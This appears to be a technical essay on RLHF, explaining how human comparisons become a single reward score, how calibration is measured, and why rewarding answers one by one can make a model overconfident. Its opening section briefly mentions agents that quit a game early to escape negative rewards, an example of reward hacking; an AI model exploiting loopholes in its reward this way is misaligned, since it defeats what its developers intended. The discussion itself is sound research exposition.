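# Specifying what a model should be like beyond a single human reward: calibration and RLHF

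## How human judgements become one reward, and what calibration means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers of language models apply it after a network has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents. That first stage produces the base model, which simply continues whatever text it receives. All later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant. In the RLHF stage, people compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will pick. The reward model gives each answer a single score that stands for human approval, and training adjusts the language model until its answers score well.

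Developers want an assistant's answers to be helpful, true, harmless and concise, and to express some doubt where the model is likely to be wrong. This raises the questions of whether a single number for approval can capture all of these properties, and what happens to a property it leaves out when training optimizes hard for that number. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is a good property to examine for two reasons. First, no single answer displays it. Someone who reads "I'm 90% sure" cannot tell from that answer whether such claims are right nine times in ten. Second, OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 documented a loss of calibration after post-training.

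### From comparisons to a score

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer has to write a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. This is hard for open-ended tasks, and systems can exploit loopholes in hand-written rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards. Human choices can replace such rules. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither is the correct one, but a reader can still prefer one of them. The idea of learning from such preferences goes back to two independent papers of 2011, and the name RLHF came later.

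OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, describes the now familiar procedure. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them (instruction tuning). The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine machine-written answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a set of nine yields 36 comparisons. To build the reward model, OpenAI removed the layer of the instruction-tuned network that produces word probabilities and trained the rest to output one number for a prompt and an answer.

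The link between that number and the human choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only gaps between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it at the average score of the contractors' own answers.

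Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. Pushed too far, this finds answers that the reward model overrates, so developers add a penalty for straying from the starting point. In the usual notation, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out compactly, training looks for the model π that maximises

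$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(y) \right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{0})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π₀ and is zero when the two are identical. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises this change. For InstructGPT, the starting model was the instruction-tuned one, and OpenAI's preferred version added a term to preserve the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The two-term objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses to rewrite the Bradley–Terry formula in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Developers can then train on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

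### Several qualities, one choice

The rater, rather than a formula, weighs helpfulness, honesty and the other qualities against each other. If one answer is more useful and the other more accurate, the rater decides which is better overall and passes on only that preference. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but for the final evaluations OpenAI put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Under the written guidance, raters should normally prefer the more truthful and harmless answer, unless the other one is much more helpful, only slightly worse on those two counts, and the task is not a high-stakes one such as medical advice. The guidance treated brevity as part of helpfulness and told raters to mark down rambling. The contractors also ticked separate boxes about each answer, including one for hallucination, meaning made-up information, but the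 reward model's training loss uses only the rankings.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and picked the "more helpful and honest" of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Workers could also mark how strongly they felt, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally, regardless of strength. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on both sets handled both, and larger models did so more easily. This supports using a single number as the reward, since it can represent two conflicting qualities if the human choices include enough examples of each.

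The reward model did less well on honesty. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it picked the intended answer 86% of the time, but in its three most confident errors it scored a thorough-looking answer with mistakes above an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a fluent explanation of how US presidential elections work, with wrong figures, scored far above "I don't know the answer". Anthropic's staff had written the bad answer by hand, while the reward model had learned only from machine-written text, so the example may overstate the problem. But the training data had the same bias. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred responses with links that led nowhere.

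Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model learns what people approve of, and that people can approve of an answer that isn't good. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) likewise found that overall preference scores under-represent factuality.

What people approve of also differs somewhat from what they say they want. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a public dataset in which 1,396 people first rated the importance of several attributes of AI responses and then scored 29,347 responses from 21 models. They rated helpfulness and factuality highest, at about 90 and 89 out of 100. Yet length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as strongly associated with the scores as text measures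 designed to capture the seven attributes in the analysis. This shows that much else goes into a score, but not that raters ignore their own priorities, because the text measures are crude and the same people did favour models that others perceived as strong on the attributes they cared about. Confidence that matches accuracy was not among the seven attributes.

Some of the human judgements that go into the reward are noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one annotator in the same dataset scored a stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

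Lambert writes that preference modelling, at best, "compresses a multi-dimensional reward landscape into a single scalar function". The dimensions can also be assessed separately, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), where the annotation prompts ask for one assessment of instruction following and another of honesty, including whether the text's confidence fits its correctness. This helps with the compression, but each assessment still concerns one answer, while calibration is a property of many answers taken together.

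### Calibration is not accuracy

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

If a model is calibrated, about eighty of every hundred answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A calibrated model need not be very accurate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. Two models that are both right 90% of the time can differ greatly in use if one gives low confidence to most of its errors and the other expresses the same confidence in every answer.

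A reward model can be calibrated too, and this can be confused with the calibration of the language model. Bai and colleagues checked whether the reward model's Bradley–Terry probabilities matched how often people chose the higher-scoring answer, and for helpfulness data they matched very well. But this check only measures calibration to human choices, so it doesn't ensure that the language model's confidence matches the facts.

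Measuring calibration takes two things for each answer, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a verdict of right or wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into groups ("bins") of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \right|$$

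where n with subscript m is the number of answers in group m. The Brier score does without groups. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The third common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

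$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(\text{confidence}_{\text{right}} > \text{confidence}_{\text{wrong}})$$

Low is good for the first two. For AUROC, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing achieves.

Suppose a model answers twenty questions. It gives ten of its answers 90% confidence, and seven of those are right. It gives the other ten 30% confidence, and five are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2 in both groups, and each group holds half of the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20. For the Brier score, the first group contributes 7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9² = 2.5 and the second contributes 5 × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3² = 2.9. The total is 5.4, which divided by twenty gives a score of 0.27.

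| Confidence attached to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 30% | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 70% and 50% | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 60% for every answer | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The last row shows the weakness of ECE. Twelve of the twenty answers are right, so a model that gives every answer 60% confidence has an ECE of zero, even though its confidences don't distinguish one answer from another. The Brier score differs between the last two rows, but only slightly. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. But it combines calibration with how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones, so a poor Brier score alone does not show which of the two is the problem. AUROC, unlike ECE, does not measure calibration. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so it is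 the same for the first row, which is badly calibrated, and the second, which is perfectly calibrated.

ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. If all twenty answers in the first row go into one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so ECE is zero, because overconfidence in one half cancels underconfidence in the other. Ten or fifteen equal bins are common, but few papers justify the choice.

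A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point per bin, so it shows differences between bins that the average hides. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In the example, the 90% group is overconfident and falls below the line, while the 30% group is underconfident and falls above it. Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent very few answers.

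### Three places to look for a model's confidence

So far, each answer has come with a confidence number. For a language model, researchers have to choose how to get that number, and different methods can give different values for the same answer.

Token confidence is the probability that the model's output layer assigns to the answer. Models build text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, usually with a correction for length. A single setting, the temperature T, rescales these probabilities. The network produces a raw score z for each option k, and

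$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k / T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. With two options at 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 gives 75% and 25%, and a temperature of 0.5 gives roughly 99% and 1%. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues fitted one temperature to an overconfident image classifier on held-out data and cut its ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. When a correction this simple works, the main problem was the scale of the network's confidences, which still contained the information about which answers to trust.

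Stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence, is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "80%". Behavioural confidence, the third kind, shows in whether the model hedges, expresses doubt or declines to answer. Hedging is informative only if the model hedges on some answers and not others. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that users see only the text, so they rely on stated and behavioural confidence, while token confidence matters to researchers and to software with access to the probabilities. Researchers sometimes also measure consistency, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) lists, by asking the same question repeatedly and seeing how stable the answers are.

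*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared token and stated confidence on the same questions and found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above token confidence and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. For Gemma-3-4B, a small open model that got 16% of the questions right, ECE was 0.50 by token confidence and 0.78 by stated confidence. Both are very poor, but someone who saw only the first would underestimate how misleading the model's stated confidence was.

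Even the token probability of an answer depends on the context in which it is measured. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question sets, held each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the token probability in different contexts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence figure. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, this change reversed which had the lower ECE, token probability or stated confidence. Using a different ECE estimator shifted the comparison far less, by at most 0.03, so the concern about bins, though sound in principle, matters less here. The effect of context was weaker in base models, so in any study that compares a base model with its post-trained version, the choice of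 prompt may affect one more than the other.

Part of the gap between the kinds of calibration may lie inside the network. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear readout of a model's internal activity gives a well-calibrated estimate of whether its answer is right, and that the activity encodes stated confidence in a nearly perpendicular direction. This suggests that a model can contain a good estimate of its own accuracy and still state a confidence unrelated to it.

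## Theory: what a single number can and cannot express

Reinforcement learning used a single number as its reward long before anyone applied the method to language models. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a scalar (single-number) reward. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the three dogmas that have shaped the field.

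*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) assumes that a designer can, in principle, induce any behaviour with a suitable reward, but its main claim is different and bolder. In its strongest form, the hypothesis is that all intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward, and that even a simple reward can produce those abilities in a rich enough environment. A squirrel that only minimises hunger needs perception, memory and enough social sense to mislead its rivals about where the nuts are. A system that gets one point for each round pebble it collects might learn about tides, invent quarrying tools and persuade people to help. The main evidence is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned openings, tactics and endgames although it was rewarded only for winning or losing.

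This claim is about abilities, and it offers little reassurance to someone who wants an honest assistant, because the squirrel's bluffing counts as a success. Sutton's claim is more relevant to RLHF, as is a remark Silver and colleagues make in passing that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and an aversion to risk. Much of the dispute is about whether weighted combinations are enough.

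### When preferences reduce to one number

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. It defines a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is everything a system has observed and done. Because outcomes are uncertain, the preferences also cover gambles, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another. For a language model, a history can be a prompt with a complete answer, and the model's output probabilities are the gamble. Four of the five conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, and Bowling and colleagues added the fifth.

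| Condition | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two options have a ranking, even if it is a tie | Declining to compare, say, justice with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing the same chance of C into both A and B leaves their order unchanged | Limits on averages, where an option's acceptability depends on what accompanies it |
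| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Absolute priorities that no amount of a lesser good can outweigh |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step | Goals in which the value of a step depends on earlier steps |

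The first four conditions hold if and only if there is a utility function u that gives each history a number and ranks gambles by their average:

$$u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i \, u(h_i)$$

This number may depend on the whole history. With the fifth condition, the value builds up step by step from Markov rewards, which each depend only on the current step. The converse is also proved, so a goal that breaks any of the five conditions has no matching Markov reward.

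RLHF usually scores a complete answer, so the score can depend on everything in the text, and the fifth condition matters little within a single answer. The other four still apply, and they become hard to meet when a goal concerns many answers or many people.

### Absolute priorities and changing goals

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). One of their examples is a lexicographic order, in which the second criterion only breaks ties in the first. If honesty comes first, helpfulness only decides between equally honest answers. They point out that no scalar can represent some orders of this kind.

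A single number can rank answers by honesty first and helpfulness second if raters grade both in whole points from 0 to 10. The score 11 × honesty + helpfulness gives the right order, because one point of honesty adds 11 and helpfulness can add at most 10. This is impossible only on a continuous scale, where every level of honesty would need its own stretch of the number line and there are more levels than separate stretches. Raters don't make distinctions that fine, so the impossibility matters less for whole answers than it seems.

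But the whole-point score no longer gives honesty absolute priority once chance is involved. An answer with 1 for honesty and 0 for helpfulness scores 11. A model that always gets 10 for helpfulness but earns its one point of honesty only once in eleven answers has an average score of (21 + 10 × 10)/11, which is also 11, although its average honesty is only 0.09. If the weight on honesty were 1,000 instead of 11, the model would need an average honesty of 0.99 to match the honest answer's score. A large weight therefore comes close to absolute priority without reaching it, as the continuity condition implies. It also magnifies every mistake the reward model makes about honesty.

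Vamplew and colleagues also argue that a system trained on one combined number can't adapt quickly when priorities change, because it never received the components separately. This objection is about missing information, since a scalar reward may still express the new priorities well. It also applies to language models. OpenAI's priorities for InstructGPT, for instance, changed between the training labels and the final evaluations, and a reward model trained on the overall rankings has no separate weights to adjust for such a change. A developer with separate scores could at least reweight them.

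### Three answers and two qualities

Suppose a model can give three answers to a question about combining two medicines. The bold answer gives a full dosage plan and no warning, the guarded answer only tells the user to see a doctor, and the balanced answer gives some general information and names the main danger. The user needs an answer that scores at least 3 points for helpfulness and at least 3 for caution.

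| Answer | Helpfulness | Caution | Weighted sum (weights w and 1 − w) | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| Guarded | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Only the balanced answer is acceptable, but no weighted sum picks it. For any w between 0 and 1, either 10w or 10(1 − w) is at least 5, so one of the other answers always scores higher. Vamplew and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that no linear weighting selects the solutions where the frontier of best possible trade-offs curves inwards.

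The minimum rule in the last column picks the balanced answer, and it too gives each answer a single number. A scalar reward can therefore handle this case, and the weighted sum causes the failure. Raters who compare whole answers don't have to add anything up. If four in five choose the balanced answer over each of the others, the Bradley–Terry formula puts its score ln 4, or about 1.4, above theirs. So the reward model can learn something like the minimum rule without anyone writing it down.

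If the requirement instead applies to averages, helpfulness and caution must each average at least 3 over many such answers. A model that gives the bold answer half the time and the guarded answer half the time averages 5 on both. None of its users gets an acceptable answer, yet it passes by a wider margin than a model that always gives the balanced answer, so a rule about averages is the wrong rule for this user.

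Other goals really are about averages or other properties of many answers, calibration among them, and here a score for single answers runs into trouble. Take the goal of making the lower of the two averages as high as possible. The half-and-half model beats both a model that always gives the bold answer and one that always gives the guarded answer. But whatever score r a developer assigns,

$$\frac{r(\text{bold}) + r(\text{guarded})}{2} \le \max\{r(\text{bold}),\, r(\text{guarded})\}$$

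so the average reward of the mixture can never exceed that of both its parts.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version. They consider goals defined on the average totals of several rewards, such as maximising the lowest average, meeting as many thresholds as possible, or maximising one average subject to a floor on another. A single reward can rank all policies (ways of behaving) in the same order as such a goal only if the goal amounts to a fixed weighted sum of the rewards. The exceptions are trivial, such as a floor that every policy meets.

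Requiring a reward to match the whole order of policies is a strict standard. Skalse and Abate show that for any one deterministic policy, there is always a reward that ranks it best. They require the full order because training seldom finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies determines what a developer gets. The same reason applies to language models.

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can answer that goals of this kind are not rational. Bowling and colleagues show that a floor on an average breaks the independence condition, and the medicine example also breaks it. If the goal is the highest average helpfulness with average caution of at least 3, a model that always gives the balanced answer (4 for helpfulness, 4 for caution) is better than one that always gives the bold answer (10 and 0), which fails the floor. If half of each model's answers are replaced with guarded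 ones (0 and 10), the averages become 2 and 7 for the first model and 5 and 5 for the second. Both now meet the floor and the second is more helpful, so the preference has flipped. Whether this is irrational depends on what the floor is for. A hospital that can tolerate only a limited number of errors has good reason to judge a policy by what it is combined with.

The objective in RLHF is also not quite a plain average, which softens the result. The Kullback–Leibler penalty depends on all of the model's probabilities, and with it the best policy is usually a mixture:

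$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives the bold and guarded answers equal probability and the balanced answer scores very low. Scoring the bold answer about 0.85β above the guarded one then yields 70% bold answers and 30% guarded ones, which is the most helpful mixture that meets the floor. A developer can therefore hit a target average by tuning the gap, but the right gap depends on β and on the starting model. Finding it requires measuring the averages, because the requirement is on an average and isn't expressed in the score of any single answer.

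### Consistency, risk and reversibility

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each definition, it proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. In one example, a robot on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another example has two situations and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses a different action in each situation. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes both actions optimal in each situation, so the unacceptable policies, which choose the same action in both, are optimal too.

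Tasks that no reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, and in nearly all of the environments a reward could express only some of the sets. The share of sets it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

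The proof assumes that the reward cannot depend on earlier steps. Bowling and colleagues trace the two-action example to their fifth condition, and note that later work removed the problem by including the necessary history in the state. Scoring a whole answer likewise lets the reward depend on earlier steps within that answer, so a reward model can penalise a text that mixes British and American spelling while accepting either one used consistently.

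The same problem arises when a requirement covers separate answers. Suppose one prompt asks whether the first of two obscure rivers is longer than the second, and another asks the reverse. Even if nobody has checked the lengths, a developer can require that exactly one answer be yes. But if each answer gets its own score, any scores that make yes–no and no–yes both optimal also make yes–yes optimal. The developer could solve this by scoring the two answers together or by finding out the rivers' lengths.

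Using more than one number also lets a reward express more. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some multidimensional reward characterises it, but gives no algorithm for checking the conditions. For the rivers, it would be enough to count yeses and noes separately and require at least one of each. According to Bowling and colleagues, this added expressiveness always requires breaking at least one of their five conditions.

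To examine attitudes to risk, Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person might prefer the sure 5. Economists model this caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the amount earned. The sure option is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward cannot express such a function of the total reward, at least for the discount rates used in practice. If two Markov rewards put all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their totals can differ only by a shift and a change of scale.

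Skalse and Abate also name an exception. In tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each end point, any transformation is possible. They set it aside because using it requires detailed knowledge of the environment. But text generation is tree-shaped, since exactly one path leads to each sequence of tokens, and the reward model scores the finished text anyway. A developer who wants risk aversion about single answers can transform the score, so Silver and colleagues are right about RLHF on this point.

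Human comparisons can fail to teach the reward model how bad a bad answer is. Suppose 95% of raters prefer a correct dosage to a dangerous one, and 95% prefer a clean text to one with a typo. The Bradley–Terry formula gives both pairs the same score gap of about 3, because the gap depends on the share of raters who prefer the better answer, not on how much harm the worse one would do. A scalar could express the difference in harm, but these comparisons contain no information about it.

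Skalse and Abate's remaining class is modal tasks, which depend on what is possible and not only on what happens. Their example is always being *able* to return to the starting point. An ordinary reward can match such a task in any one known environment, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. Such requirements rarely arise in ordinary question answering. They matter more for a language model that edits files, if the user must always be able to undo a change. A list of forbidden commands may ensure this on one computer but fail on another that has no backups.

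### One score for many people

So far there has been one goal to express. In practice, developers pool comparisons from many raters, and the pool can break the transitivity condition even if every rater satisfies it. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, a third rank them Y, Z, X, and a third rank them Z, X, Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. To reproduce these majorities, Bradley–Terry scores would have to satisfy

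$$r(X) - r(Y) = r(Y) - r(Z) = r(Z) - r(X) = \ln 2$$

The three differences always add up to zero, but here they would have to add up to three times ln 2, or about 2.08, so no such scores exist. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although every pair has a clear majority. The same happens with a single rater if helpfulness, accuracy and brevity rank the answers in these three orders and the rater picks whichever answer in a pair wins on two of the three criteria.

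The raters in this example are split about as evenly as they can be. Two drawn at random would agree on about 56% of comparisons, well below the rate among InstructGPT's labellers. Cycles are therefore probably not the norm in data like theirs, though some could still occur despite the higher average agreement.

One score can also misrepresent a pool that has no cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a choice but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater was or which criterion they had in mind. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that credits an answer for every comparison it wins, regardless of which answer it beats. This is because, if all pairs appear equally often, the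 best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the scores rank answers by their actual win totals.

Scoring answers by their total wins can overrule a majority. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, for 6 wins. B gets 7 wins, five over C and two over A, so it scores highest even though most raters prefer A. Without C in the dataset, A would score higher than B. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer sampled.

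Some people defend Borda count, and B is arguably the better choice here, since two raters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. But developers adopt this voting rule without choosing it, and the final score doesn't show that the raters disagreed. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide range is a sign of hidden context. When they applied this to chatbot data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, it made the resulting system less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

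*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against standard requirements from voting theory. One is that an answer everyone prefers to another should score higher. Another is that if the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, the scores should follow it. The five-rater example already violates this second requirement. The first is met when each answer has its own free score, because an answer that everyone ranks above another also wins more comparisons. But when the reward must be a linear function of an answer's features, as in the paper, Bradley–Terry fitting and a broad family of related methods can violate both requirements. Real reward models learn their features during training, so the result applies to them less directly. The paper also constructs rules that satisfy both requirements and still produce a single reward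 function, so the failures are due more to the fitting method than to the use of a single number.

A more radical reply is to stop scoring answers individually. A preference model that compares two answers can represent a cycle, because it only has to predict which answer wins each pairing. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* links one training method that uses such a model to a game in which a policy competes against itself until no rival would win more than half of the comparisons against it. For the cycle of X, Y and Z, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

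*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) drops completeness instead. Raters may answer that two options are incomparable, a response that developers commonly discard. The paper extends the Bradley–Terry formula by giving each option several utilities. The preference between two options depends on the sum of the differences in their utilities, and the incomparable response depends on the spread of those differences. For the bold and guarded medical answers, the differences are +10 and −10, which sum to zero. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model with equal weights would therefore predict a 50% split, just as it would for two identical answers. The extended model can distinguish the medical answers from identical ones because the spread is large.

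Using several utilities instead of one has drawbacks. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in the extreme cases has a convex loss, so fitting can get stuck in a poor solution. They also assume that the developer knows the number of objectives in advance and that raters answer "incomparable" only when objectives conflict, although raters may also do so because the question is unclear. Finally, several utilities do not determine a single best policy, so the developer still has to decide how much caution to give up for more helpfulness.

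## Theory: why rewarding answers one by one leaves calibration unprotected

Calibration, like the floors on averages in the previous section, is a requirement on many answers taken together, so a rater can't judge it from a single answer, even after looking up the facts. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on how many answers a check needs. If the stated confidence is 20 percentage points too high, about 150 answers with that same stated confidence are enough to detect it, with at most a 5% risk of either a false alarm or a miss. If it is 10 points too high, about 600 are enough.

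A reward for single answers may still produce calibration, depending on what the reward scores and how the training objective changes the model's probabilities.

### The optimum of the RLHF objective

For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of answer y, and π(y) the trained model's. The objective is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

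$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Let Z be the sum of π₀(y)e^{r(y)/β} over all answers. Dividing by Z turns these products into probabilities:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*). Only the second term depends on the trained model, and it reaches its maximum of zero only when π = π\*, so π\* is the optimum. At this optimum, an answer's probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

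Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. For example, if the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the optimum is the starting model conditioned on its text being inoffensive. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for any β.

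Updating on evidence preserves calibration only if the evidence is new and is counted once. RLHF guarantees neither. Since e^{r/β} is e^r raised to the power 1/β, setting β to 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times. The reward may also add no information beyond what the starting model already contains.

Take a type of question on which the starting model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4. A is right on 60% of these questions and B on the other 40%, and the model can't tell which are which. It is perfectly calibrated. A verifiable reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one then averages 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With β = 0.1,

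$$\pi^*(A) = \frac{0.6\, e^{6}}{0.6\, e^{6} + 0.4\, e^{4}} = \frac{242.1}{242.1 + 21.8} \approx 0.92$$

The model's token confidence in A is now 92%, but A is still right on only 60% of the questions.

| β | Token confidence in A | How often A is right | How often a sampled answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
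| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last column shows why training does this. A model that samples its answers is right more often if it gives the better answer more often. But someone who always takes the model's most likely answer gains nothing from this change, because the most likely answer was already A.

The reward in this example makes no mistakes about truth, so neither a careless rater nor a bad reward model is to blame. Korbak and colleagues make the same point about the extreme case. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Average reward weights each answer's score by its probability, so moving probability from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one always raises it. The reward for a given answer doesn't depend on how probable the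 model made that answer. Pre-training, by contrast, scores the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. This is a proper scoring rule, so the best a base model can do is match the true frequencies.

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and variety, and mention usable uncertainty estimates as one reason to care about the whole distribution. In the example, the penalty keeps B at 8%, so the distribution hasn't collapsed, but it is no longer calibrated.

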